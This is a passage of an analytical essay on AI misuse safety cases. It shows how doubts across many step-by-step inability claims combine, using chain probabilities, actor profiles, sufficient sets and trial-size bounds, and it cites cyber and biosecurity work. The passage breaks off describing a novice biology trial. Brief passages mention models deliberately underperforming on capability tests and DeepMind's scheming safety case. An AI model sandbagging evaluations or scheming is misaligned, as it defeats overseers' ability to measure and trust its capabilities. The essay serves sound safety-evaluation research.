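# Combining the doubts in many step-by-step claims that an AI model cannot help with misuse

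## What a claim of inability says and what it leaves in doubt

An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is safe to release because it is not capable enough to help anyone do serious harm. Developers usually divide a harmful process into stages, test the model on each, and conclude each time that it gives no help that matters. Each conclusion is somewhat uncertain, and the doubts accumulate. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of ten conclusions and the errors behind them are independent, the reviewer should be only about 60% confident that all ten are true (0.95 to the tenth power is 0.599). If no two of the errors could occur together, the figure drops to 50% (own calculation). A single error can be enough for the model to enable serious harm, because someone may already be able to manage the other nine stages.

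### Safety cases and inability arguments

Developers can set out such an argument in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the format's formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, long before its use for AI. A safety case has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which states the conditions under which the case holds. In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

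AI companies have begun to work this way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out part of its risk assessment as numbered claims, such as "Threat modeling is sufficient".

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four grounds for safety: inability (the model cannot do harm), control (safeguards stop it from doing harm), trustworthiness (it could do harm but reliably does not) and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for it). The paper's standard inability argument has several parts, all of which must hold. A red team, a group of testers playing the adversary, must find the strategies by which users could do harm. It must then design proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The model must fail these tasks even after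 further training to succeed at them, and that training must reliably bring out what the model can do. The model must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use. Finally, the red team must be about as good as real users at finding harmful strategies. Clymer and colleagues think this could be difficult to justify, because testers are unlikely to find the best scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and use tools) for any given task.

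*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show how the parts of a safety case fit together. The main claim is that a developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: detection takes at most one day, revising the safety case at most five, and shutdown at most one. These limits add up to seven days, but they support the main claim only if the activities follow one another without delay. Such a condition, on which an inference in the safety case depends, is called a side-claim. The lowest-level claims rest on evidence. For example, a successful drill supports the claim about shutdown if the drill resembled a real emergency, which is another side-claim. If a reviewer then learns that staff would ignore the procedure under pressure, that is a defeater,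 a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference from one to the other.

### The cyber template and its presumption

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe implicitly relies on an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) made that argument explicit for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which gives more detail than earlier sketches.

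Their objective is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because, they say, nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for these systems. They then turn to risk models, each of which names an actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In one example, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The actors are ranked from a novice with no technical training up to a well-resourced state. The technical non-expert, who might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, ranks just above the novice.

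A developer cannot test a risk model directly, so the next level down is a set of proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver proves success by finding a string hidden in the target system, with one set of tasks for discovering weaknesses and another for exploiting them. The pass marks correspond to what actors on different rungs can do unaided. The bottom level is the evaluations, in which the model attempts the tasks alone or with a human overseer, or human participants attempt them with the model's help. Each step from one level to the next depends on side-claims. One is that the testers brought out the model's full ability, which would be false if they prompted it badly or if the model deliberately underperformed. Goemans and colleagues support some side-claims with evidence and assume others, including that they have identified every main way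 in which testers could fail to bring the ability out.

In an example that splits cyber risk into separate risk models, Goemans and colleagues presume in a footnote that acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The same idea appears in a side-claim about the whole range of dangers (cyber, chemical and biological, loss of control), which requires that the developer has identified all the major domains and that their risks are acceptable both individually and in total. For support they point to outside assessors and standard hazard analyses, but they place the matter outside the scope of the template. They also list as a defeater that scores within or between sets of tasks may interact, so that the combined score misses part of what the model can do in the world.

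The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that it treats each claim as either wholly established or not, and suggests that developers give each claim a probability and carry the probabilities up through the structure. Still, the template has no calculation where one is needed, and the presumption covers two different quantities. One is the risk that the claims permit. Ten risks of one in a million, each acceptable on its own, can total one in a hundred thousand (own calculation), and developers must decide separately whether that total is acceptable. The other is the chance that some of the claims are false, in which case the permitted risks are the wrong figures to add.

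Goemans and colleagues offer a way to limit the number of claims, which is to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models. They reason that if the system cannot enable the least sophisticated harmful acts, it probably cannot enable the harder ones. This works if difficulty runs along a single scale, but it works less well for a process whose stages require unrelated skills, because a stage that is easy for one actor may stop another.

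Later work has mostly recognised the missing calculation without supplying it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for making companies' danger thresholds comparable, adopts a six-part method that ends with aggregation into an overall risk estimate. It works out the scenario and the risk model, a chain of six stages for biological misuse, but gives only initial findings for the remaining parts, including aggregation.

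### Steps, actors and doubt

Building a pendulum clock can serve as a harmless example. Suppose it takes ten steps, where a step is a stage the builder must complete for the whole to succeed. Step 2 is calculating the gear ratios, and steps 5 and 6 are precise metalwork. A retired machinist can do every step except 2, and a cabinet-maker can do every step except 2, 5 and 6. The machinist and the cabinet-maker are examples of actor profiles, which are stated types of user defined by their skills, their resources and the steps they can already complete. A bottleneck step is one that a given actor is unlikely to complete unaided and that therefore limits that actor's success, so the machinist has one and the cabinet-maker has three.

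Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, from using the model rather than other available means. Suppose the machinist and the cabinet-maker each have a 10% chance of getting through step 2 with books and a search engine, and a model raises this to 60%. Suppose also that the cabinet-maker has a 10% chance at each of steps 5 and 6, where the model doesn't help, and that everything else is certain to go well. The model then raises the machinist's chance of a working clock from 10% to 60%, and the cabinet-maker's from 0.1% to 0.6% (own calculation, with invented figures and independent chances at each step). The same help on step 2 therefore gives an uplift on the finished clock of 50 percentage points for the machinist and half a point for the cabinet-maker.

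The claim that a model gives no uplift is definite only when it specifies for whom, on which step, and compared with what. The literature on misuse supports specifying both the step and the user. On biological weapons, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) locates AI's role mainly in making certain steps of an already known pathway easier or more accessible, since there had been no credible claims of models suggesting new pathways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that finds the evidence on uplift mixed, notes that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

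The size of the increase matters too. In the cyber template, uplift means raising an actor to a higher rung, so an improvement that stops just short of the next rung doesn't count. Barrett and colleagues include this sort of shift in meaning in their checklist of defeaters. Their example is a safety case in which "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the upper claims than in the ones supporting them.

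A step claim is a claim that the model does not raise a stated actor profile's chance of completing one step above a stated limit. An example is "The model does not raise the machinist's chance of completing step 2 above 15%." The doubt in a step claim is the probability, given the evidence, that it is false. If a reviewer who has studied the tests thinks the claim is 95% likely to be true, the doubt is 5%.

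The two percentages are easy to confuse. The 15% limit concerns machinists and gear ratios, while the 5% concerns how far the tests can be trusted. Barrett and colleagues draw a comparison with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose predictions of sun are right 95% of the time. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and isn't part of the forecast. The two percentages are still related. The AI Security Institute advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. If machinists in a trial reached 14% with the model's help, a small flaw in the trial could hide that the limit has been passed, whereas it would take a larger flaw if they reached 10%.

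### All true, or at least one false

The developer needs what may be called the overall claim: every step claim is true, and the list of steps and actors is complete. Write S₁ to S₁₀ for ten step claims and K for completeness. The overall claim O is then a conjunction:

O = K and S₁ and S₂ and … and S₁₀

Denying a conjunction means asserting that at least one of its members is false, so the denial of O is a disjunction:

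not-O = not-K or not-S₁ or not-S₂ or … or not-S₁₀

Barrett and colleagues take this step when they derive a rule for adding up doubts. The chance that all the claims are true and the chance that at least one is false sum to one, so a 40% chance that at least one is false means a 60% chance that all are true. The size of these chances depends on how much the claims tend to fail together, which the rules for combining doubts take into account.

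Writing down both the conjunction and the disjunction is still useful in practice. A developer naturally thinks in conjunctions, gathering support for each claim until the set looks complete. A critic has an easier job, because showing that any one claim fails is enough. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, as in a trial, and the disjunction is in effect an outline of that risk case.

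A single true inability claim is enough, however, if the user can do nothing alone and depends on the model for every step. If a clock takes ten steps, a model that is useless at any one of them cannot deliver a clock to such a user. Google DeepMind's published safety case on scheming (covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend) has a similar structure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes DeepMind as arguing that a misaligned model would need both strong stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The part about abilities fails only if both inability claims are false. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the probability that both are false is 1% (own calculation), although the premise that a model needs both abilities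 is also open to doubt.

The scheming model has to supply both abilities itself, but a person who misuses a model brings their own skills. The machinist can already do nine of the steps, so the model's inability to do metalwork gives no protection in that case. People with many different gaps in their skills will use a widely released model, so a developer who claims that it helps nobody has to defend the claim of inability for every step that could be the only one somebody is missing.

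### Doubt about a claim and the chance of harm

A 40% chance that some step claim is false is not a 40% chance of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula that keeps the two apart. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument that it will not happen,

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not-A) P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster, X, at one in a billion. That figure is P(X | A), the risk if the report's argument, A, is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster given a flaw, the total risk, P(X), is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues also consider a report that concludes the disaster is impossible. P(X | A) is then zero, but P(X) can still be above zero. The strongest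 form of inability argument is of this kind.

A can also stand for the overall claim. Suppose the reviewer is 60% confident in it, and the yearly risk of serious harm through the model's help is one in a million if the claim is true and one in a thousand if it is false. The total risk is then about four in ten thousand a year, nearly all of it from the case where the claim is false. If the risk in that case is one in a hundred thousand instead, the total is under five in a million (own calculation, with invented figures). The reviewer's doubt is 40% in both examples, but the smaller total might fall within a decision-maker's risk tolerance, the largest added risk that he or she accepts, and the larger one well outside it.

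Even if a step claim is false, harm requires someone who has the matching gap, wants to do the harm, turns to this model and gets through all the remaining steps. The chance of harm also depends on how far off the claim is. If the model raises machinists' success rate to 16% when the claimed limit was 15%, the claim is false but the added chance of harm is small. A rise to 60% would add much more. A developer can legitimately concede a large doubt about the claim and rely on a small chance of harm, but that small chance is a further claim that needs evidence, and Ord and colleagues warn that it is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw.

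## Listing which missing steps would be enough, and for which actors

A person's attempt at misuse succeeds only if every step succeeds. But different people lack different steps, and misuse can occur if the model helps just one of them complete the steps they lack. A reviewer therefore has to work out which steps each type of actor is missing before deciding which claims about individual steps matter.

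### The chain for one actor

Take a process with n steps and a single actor. Write p₁ for the actor's chance of completing step 1, p₂ for the chance of completing step 2 given success at step 1, and so on, so that each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. The chance of finishing is then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This is the chain rule of probability. It is exact even if the steps are not independent, because each factor already accounts for what we learn about the actor from the earlier successes.

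Biosecurity researchers have used chains of this kind for some time. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) uses one with six steps, from forming the intent to releasing the agent, and compares each scenario with a version in which the actor also has AI. At one bottleneck, it compares an actor who has a search engine with one who has a search engine and a chatbot. The difference in risk depends on the cases in which only one of them succeeds. The paper calls it reasonable to assume that the chatbot helps, but it has no data on how much, and a risk manager would need that to judge whether the increase in risk is acceptable. It instead rates each step's chance of success by hand, with the first three rated high and the last three low or medium, so help with the later steps would be more worrying.

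The chain formula also limits what help on a single step can do. Suppose the model raises the actor's chance at step i from pᵢ to pᵢ′ and leaves the other factors alone. Those factors cancel when one divides the new chance of finishing by the old:

P(success with the model) / P(success without it) = pᵢ′ / pᵢ ≤ 1 / pᵢ

The inequality holds because pᵢ′ cannot exceed 1. Perfect help on a step that the actor would complete half the time can at most double the chance of finishing, while perfect help on a step that the actor would complete one time in a hundred can multiply that chance by up to a hundred.

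How much help with one step adds to an actor's chance of finishing, in absolute terms, depends on the actor's chances at the other steps, as it did for the machinist and the cabinet-maker. The difference between actors can be far larger than in that example. For instance, two actors might face the same six steps (own calculation, with invented figures). A novice has a 0.1 chance at each step, and so a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of finishing. If the model raises one step to 0.9, the novice's chance of finishing rises to 9 in 1,000,000. The other actor has a 0.9 chance at five steps and a 0.01 chance at the sixth, and so about a 0.6% chance of finishing. If the model raises the sixth step to 0.9, that actor's chance of finishing rises to 53%. This gain of nearly 53 percentage points is about 66,000 times the novice's gain of 8 in 1,000,000.

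The novice can catch up only with help on almost every step. Raising the probability of success to 0.9 on five of the six steps gives the novice only a 5.9% chance overall. Raising the sixth to 0.9 as well brings that to 53%, so most of the gain comes from whichever step is raised last.

The ceiling of 1/pᵢ can mislead when a profile lumps together people of different ability. For example, in a two-step process, half of a group might have a 0.9 chance at each step and the other half 0.1. Supplying step 1 raises the group's success from 41% to 50% (own calculation), well short of the doubling that its average chance of 0.5 at that step would allow, because most of the people who already got through step 1 were also likely to get through step 2. It is safer to calculate success for narrowly defined profiles and then combine the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does something like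 this in its biological chain, where every probability is specific to a tier of actor, since a team that clears one laboratory stage is likelier to clear the next. The paper acknowledges that its cyber chain neglects correlation between stages.

### Sufficient sets

A sufficient set is a set of steps that would let a given actor profile finish if the model supplied all of them, but not if it left any out. Which sets qualify depends on what chance of finishing counts as being able to finish. Suppose that supplying a step raises its probability of success to 0.9. If the threshold is a 50% chance of finishing, the second actor above has one sufficient set, containing only step 6, and the novice needs all six steps. If the threshold is 5%, any five steps are enough for the novice, who then has six sufficient sets.

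It is often simpler to treat each step as either within an actor's reach or missing. Each profile a then has one sufficient set, the set Mₐ of its missing steps. With U(a, i) for "the model supplies step i to profile a", harmful uplift H occurs under this condition:

H = OR over profiles a of ( AND over steps i in Mₐ of U(a, i) )

In the clock example, the machinist lacks step 2 and the cabinet-maker lacks steps 2, 5 and 6. If the model helps everyone equally, somebody new can build a clock if

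U₂ or (U₂ and U₅ and U₆)

The bracket adds nothing, since U₂ is true whenever the bracket is. With only these two people to consider, a reviewer can concentrate on step 2 and ignore the tests of metalwork. Now add a teacher of clockmaking theory who can do everything except steps 5 and 6. The condition becomes

U₂ or (U₅ and U₆)

A developer who wants to show that nobody new can build a clock must defend the claim about step 2 and at least one of the two claims about metalwork. Defending both metalwork claims gives some insurance, though how much depends on whether the two would fail together. The remaining seven steps appear in nobody's set, so the developer can leave them out of the argument as long as the list of profiles is complete. If someone lacked only step 8, the developer would have to defend the claim about that step too. People with different gaps can also work together, so the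 list should include each likely partnership as a separate profile.

If for every step there are actors who lack only that step, the condition reduces to a disjunction, U₁ or U₂ or … or Uₙ. Each step is then a sufficient set by itself, so larger sets are redundant. We need evidence about people to claim that help on any one step is enough for somebody to do harm, whereas the previous section's disjunction about false step claims follows from logic alone.

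A developer without that evidence can assume the pure disjunction as a cautious default. An AND is true only if all its members are true. So if the lists are complete and every actor who could be uplifted lacks at least one step, H can occur only if the model supplies at least one step to at least one actor. The assumption may exaggerate the danger, and under it the developer must defend every step.

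This default treats each step as either supplied or not, so it misses partial help. An actor with a 50% chance of completing each of six steps finishes all six 1.6% of the time. If the model raises each chance to 60%, and each step claim permits that increase, all six claims are true but the actor's chance of finishing triples to 4.7% (own calculation). The limits in the step claims therefore have to be tight enough that an actor who gets the permitted help at every step remains an acceptable risk.

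### Several routes through one step

A clockmaker who needs a brass gear might cut one, salvage one from an old clock or persuade a friend to make it. The step succeeds if any route does, so its probability comes from an OR inside the larger AND:

p(step) = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₘ)

Here r₁ to rₘ are the chances of success by each route. The formula assumes that the actor can try every route and that the routes succeed or fail independently. Two routes with chances of 0.1 and 0.2 give the step a 0.28 chance of success. If the model raises the first route's chance to 0.9, the step's chance rises to 0.92. But if the second route's chance were already 0.9, the same help would raise the step's chance only from 0.91 to 0.99 (own calculation).

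When a step can be completed by several routes, an analyst who considers only a difficult one will underestimate the baseline, which is how often people complete the step unaided. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes this point about acquisition and delivery, two of its six biological stages, and concludes that a chain with a single small probability for each gives a lower bound on the chance of success. A claim that the model can't help with a step also has to cover every route the actor could take, so a test in which the model fails to help anyone cut a gear is weak evidence that it can't help anyone obtain one.

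### Who is likely to be close to finishing

How many people are one step short depends on how ability varies across the population. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether the greater biological threat comes from the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones. Their model has a chain of N independent steps. The chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), rising from near zero for weak actors to near one for strong ones. Actor power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

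If an event occurs in this model, the expected perpetrator is a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. In a simplified version (own calculation, with invented figures), suppose there are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that each step has a 0.1 chance of success for a weak actor and 0.9 for a strong one. The strong actor is nine times as likely to succeed at each step, and this advantage compounds. With six steps, the one strong actor accounts for about 53 times as many expected successes as all 10,000 weak ones. With four steps, the weak actors together account for about one and a half times as many as the strong one, and with three steps, nearly fourteen times as many. An AI model that fully supplied two or three of the six steps would therefore change which type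 of actor a developer should worry about most.

The model in *Who Should We Fear More* also implies that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits actors. The chance of completing a step rises with an actor's ability along an S-shaped curve, so an actor with a fair chance at the hardest step is almost certain to complete the easier ones. The actor's overall chance, which is the product of the chances for each step, therefore depends mostly on the hardest step.

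This result weakens the case for the pure disjunction. If ability runs along a single scale, anyone who can do a hard step can also do the easier ones, so the sets of missing steps are nested. The strongest of those who fall short lack only the hardest step, and somewhat weaker actors lack that and the next hardest. The OR of ANDs then shrinks to a single term, the hardest step, just as the machinist's set made the cabinet-maker's redundant. The pure disjunction holds only if skills are specialised enough that a step one kind of expert finds easy stops another. Single-scale models assume that skills are not specialised in this way, so they can't be evidence on whether they are.

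In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Montague argued that one step is vastly harder than all the others, though only for agents capable of the very worst, global consequences. Montague reasons that such an agent's behaviour depends far more on its complicated environment than on its design, so nobody can calculate it in advance, and the necessary testing is slow and expensive. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and concludes that only highly resourced actors who intend harm could get past it. In Montague's view, neither biotechnology nor AI would remove the obstacle, because the limits are real-world data collection and logistics.

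Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, reading them as placing most of the danger in weak actors. Their own summary is nearly the opposite, since weak actors become a greater danger than strong ones only as steps are removed. The two works agree that one very hard step would dominate the chain, but Montague also claims to know which step it is. That claim rests on theory, and the multiples are not based on measurements. If Montague is right, a developer concerned only with the most extreme outcomes could base its case on a claim about that one step. The argument does not cover smaller but still very serious harms, which may have no such barrier.

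In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) studied a less extreme scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single hard step would block all attempts, and that removing any one would not guarantee success. They preferred to think of several imperfect layers of defence, where removing one layer raises the risk by less if the others are strong, and removing two can multiply it. Righetti rates two barriers as hard and a third as medium, but rates the evidence on the two hard ones as limited and expert agreement about them as only moderate.

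### Whether physical steps cap the effect of information

A language model mainly supplies information, but some steps also require equipment, materials and practical skill. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the chain formula to argue that this limits the harm. Its six biological stages are ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. Models help most with ideation and with the informational part of enhancement. The paper regards acquisition, formulation and delivery as the bottlenecks because they depend on physical means or on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice. As long as success at those stages remains unlikely, even very large gains at the informational stages may barely raise the chance of completing all six.

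The paper's evidence loosely fits this picture. Models have reached the top of the scale on written questions about biological threats, so those tests can no longer measure improvement. Anthropic's trials with experts came closer to covering the whole chain. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5, while Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. According to the paper, the samples were small, the results came without confidence intervals, and a model that recognises a trial may underperform in it.

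The argument is correct about the formula, but its implications differ by actor. Suppose that two of the six steps are informational. For a novice with a 0.1 chance at every step, perfect help on those two raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, and further information cannot raise it more. For an actor with a 0.9 chance at each of the other four steps and 0.1 at each informational one, the same help raises it from 0.66% to 66% (own calculation, with invented figures). The chance rises a hundredfold in both cases. The physical steps limit how high it can go, and that limit is high for someone with a laboratory and the skills to use it. Even for the novice, whether 1 in 10,000 is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does, and the paper assigns no values to either for biology.

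A defender of the cap could reasonably answer that people with the practical skills have usually learned the relevant facts along the way, so actors who lack only information may be rare. This seems plausible for more elementary information, but less so for specialised knowledge outside the person's field. The chain formula can't determine how many people lack only information.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also qualifies the argument. Biological design tools and laboratory automation are turning some physical and tacit barriers into informational ones, so the paper treats the reassurance as a temporary assumption that needs continued monitoring. None of the work it cites on this trend demonstrates a complete harmful process, but several systems assist with stages that the argument assumes will stay hard. The paper also acknowledges that it assumed the structure of the chain without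 measuring it, and that none of its candidate indicators tracks delivery. It remains contested whether the estimates capture the dependence between stages, and whether acquisition and delivery have enough alternative routes to count as ORs, where any one route is enough. If they do have enough routes, the cap is higher than a chain of single bottlenecks would suggest.

In cyberattacks, physical steps offer much less protection, and a model can attempt the entire sequence itself. The paper reports tests on a simulated corporate network with 32 steps. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, each completed 22 steps on average, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole sequence in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The samples are too small to support strong conclusions about this difference (2 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%). Still, the average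 number of steps a model completes does not determine how often it completes all of them. If a model can finish alone, even the largest sufficient set, which contains every step, offers no protection.

A related dispute is whether a tool must affect the whole chain to matter. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) attribute to Peppin and colleagues (2025) the view that biological tools add meaningfully to real-world risk only if they "unilaterally affect the chain". They disagree, citing Sandberg and Nelson's result on shorter chains and arguing that making several steps easier has much the same effect as removing them. They judge that ESM3, a model that predicts and designs proteins, could make four of seven steps easier, though they describe these judgements as subjective.

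If the requirement is that one tool must help at every step, the two-actor example refutes it, because an actor who lacks only the sixth step needs help only there. But help with four of the seven steps doesn't establish much danger either. A step that becomes easier counts as removed only if success at it becomes nearly certain, and Sandberg and Nelson's other result implies that help on four easy steps does little for an actor who is stopped by a fifth. The danger depends on whether the four steps include a set that would be enough for some actor, which can't be determined from the steps alone.

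### Counting the actors who are nearly there

These disagreements come down to how many people are one step short, and of which step. Let Nₐ be the number of attempts per year by profile a. Help on step i then adds the following number of expected successes per year:

Sum over profiles a of Nₐ × (pₐᵢ′ − pₐᵢ) × (a's chances at all the other steps, multiplied together)

The last factor measures how close the profile is to finishing without step i. For the two actors at the start of this section, nearly complete actors contribute more than novices if they make more than one attempt for every 66,000 by novices, so they can contribute the most even when they are very rare.

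Righetti provides the closest thing to a count, using case studies, forecasts and interviews to estimate how many people could do the technical work in the epidemic scenario. The central estimate is about 89,000 today, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000. Righetti then imagines an AI system that enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to do the laboratory work, and that also helps with operational planning. The estimate rises to about 981,000, with a range from 206,000 to 4.87 million. These estimates are subjective. Because the scenario supplies both kinds of help at once, the increase of roughly 890,000 includes people who lacked only one kind of help and people who lacked both. Only the first group bears on whether a single false claim about a step is enough.

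Righetti also estimates the yearly rate of attempts at about 0.3 per million among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, ten times the rate for science and engineering graduates. If that is roughly right, the people missing the fewest steps are also more likely to try, so their number alone would understate their share of the danger.

Evaluations usually produce a success rate for each step, which cannot fill this gap because different patterns of failure can give the same rates. If half of the participants pass each step of a two-step process, half might be able to do both steps and the rest neither, so that nobody is one step short, or everyone might be able to do exactly one step, so that everybody is. To tell these situations apart, a study would have to let each participant attempt a harmless stand-in for every step, supply a correct starting point after each failure, and record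 which steps each person failed. If each step was the only one that some participant failed, that would support the pure disjunction. If nearly all those who came close failed the same step, that would support Montague's kind of argument. If participants tended to fail certain steps together, the fuller expression with its ANDs would be needed.

A trial of ordinary size could miss the people who are only one step short. If none of 300 randomly chosen participants is in that group, its true share could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence (own calculation), and one in 66,000 was enough in the example. Researchers would do better to recruit from occupations whose members probably have most of the skills, and to estimate the size of those occupations separately. Past attempts could in principle show where people got stuck. Incident records exist for cyberattacks, but *Harmonizing AI Safety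 Thresholds* puts the modern base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, so in biology the count will rest on trials with stand-ins and on expert judgement.

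## Estimating the doubt left in a single step claim

A reviewer judging a step claim also relies mostly on trials with stand-ins and on expert judgement. Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1% of untrained hobbyists can complete step 5 of building the clock, a piece of precise metalwork, with the model's help. The developer recruits hobbyists and asks them to do a simpler piece of metalwork with the model's help, and all of them fail. The claim could still be false for four reasons.

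The developer may have drawn an unusually weak sample by chance (sampling error). The test piece may differ from the real part in a way that made failure more likely (a proxy gap). The recruits may be less able or less persistent than the hobbyists who would actually try (a user gap). Somebody may also later connect the model to design software or train it on machining manuals, making it more capable than the version tested.

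Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate a measured claim, which states only what the evidence is ("none of 299 hobbyists finished the test piece"), from a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the safety case. Their formula for the useful claim is

conf(useful claim) = P(useful claim | measured claim) × conf(side-claim)

A reviewer can put the proxy gap, the user gap and later improvement into either factor, but should not count any of them twice.

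Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that the sample was not misleading, and 90% confident about each of the proxy, the users and later improvement, assuming each time that the earlier conditions hold. By the chain rule, confidence in the step claim is then at least 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 69%. It may be higher because errors can cancel, for instance if an easy test piece makes up for weak recruits. Unlimited further trials of the same kind would remove only the sampling error and raise the figure to 73%. Halving the other three doubts instead would raise it from 69% to 81% without extra trials (own calculation, with invented figures).

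### What a run of failures can establish

Sampling error is the one part of the doubt that a reviewer can calculate. Let p be the true success rate in the test, and suppose that m independent trials all fail. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ᵐ. The bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to a small number δ:

(1 − p)ᵐ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/m)

Any higher success rate would produce m failures in a row with probability below δ. Taking logarithms gives −ln(1 − p) = ln(1/δ)/m, and since p is never larger than −ln(1 − p),

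p ≤ ln(1/δ)/m

With δ = 0.05 the numerator is almost exactly 3, so m trials with no successes put the success rate below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Putting it below 1% requires at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07 trials without a success, which rounds up to 299 (own derivation). The simpler formula, 3/m, gives 300.

Raising the confidence takes fewer extra trials than tightening the limit. With a 1% limit, going from 95% to 99% confidence takes 459 trials with no successes, while lowering the limit to 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995. A single success would invalidate either claim. A developer who allows for one success needs 473 trials to claim a 1% limit with 95% confidence. The number of trials also grows as the result approaches the limit. If the limit is 15% and 10% of machinists succeed, about 140 participants are enough for 95% confidence, but if 14% succeed it takes about 3,450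 (own calculation, with a normal approximation). A case with many steps needs more trials for each claim, because each claim needs more confidence.

All these figures assume independent trials. A developer who runs a model ten times on each of 30 tasks has 300 results, but if the model either always fails or always succeeds at a given task, the repeats add no information. The effective sample size is then 30, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1% (own calculation).

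### From a 95% bound to a probability

If the true success rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no successes in 299 trials would be less than 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. A reviewer needs the probability that the claim is false given the trial results, and calculating it requires an estimate of how likely the claim was before the trials.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the rate is either zero or exactly 1%. A clean run of 299 trials is certain in the first case and has a 4.95% chance in the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about 20. A reviewer who was 50% confident in the claim before the trials ends at 95%. One who started at 90% ends at 99.5%, and one who started at 10%, perhaps because similar models have passed the limit, ends at 69%. The doubt left after the same trials therefore ranges from 0.5% to 31% across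 these reviewers, depending on the prior.

The result also depends on which rates the reviewer considers possible. If the reviewer thinks the rate is either 0.9% or 1%, with equal chances, the clean run raises confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 57%, because such a run is almost equally likely at both rates (own calculation).

The two readings nearly agree under a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing. The probability that the rate exceeds 1% after m clean trials is then 0.99^(m+1), which is 4.9% for 299 trials. This prior is less neutral than it looks, because it gives the claim only a 1% chance before testing and spreads the rest over high success rates that a few dozen failures would rule out. A reviewer who uses it should be able to defend it for that step.

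Barrett and colleagues warn about the opposite mistake, in which confidence is high after the evidence only because it was high before. They suggest reporting how much the evidence changed the reviewer's confidence, either as the difference between the two probabilities or as the logarithm of their ratio. In the example, the trials raised the sceptic's confidence by 59 percentage points and the optimist's by 9.5. A safety case that reported only the optimist's 99.5% would not show that most of that confidence came from the prior.

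### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Few developers have close to 299 independent people attempting a step. The largest public trial of hands-on biological work had 153 participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody taught the participants any technique, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

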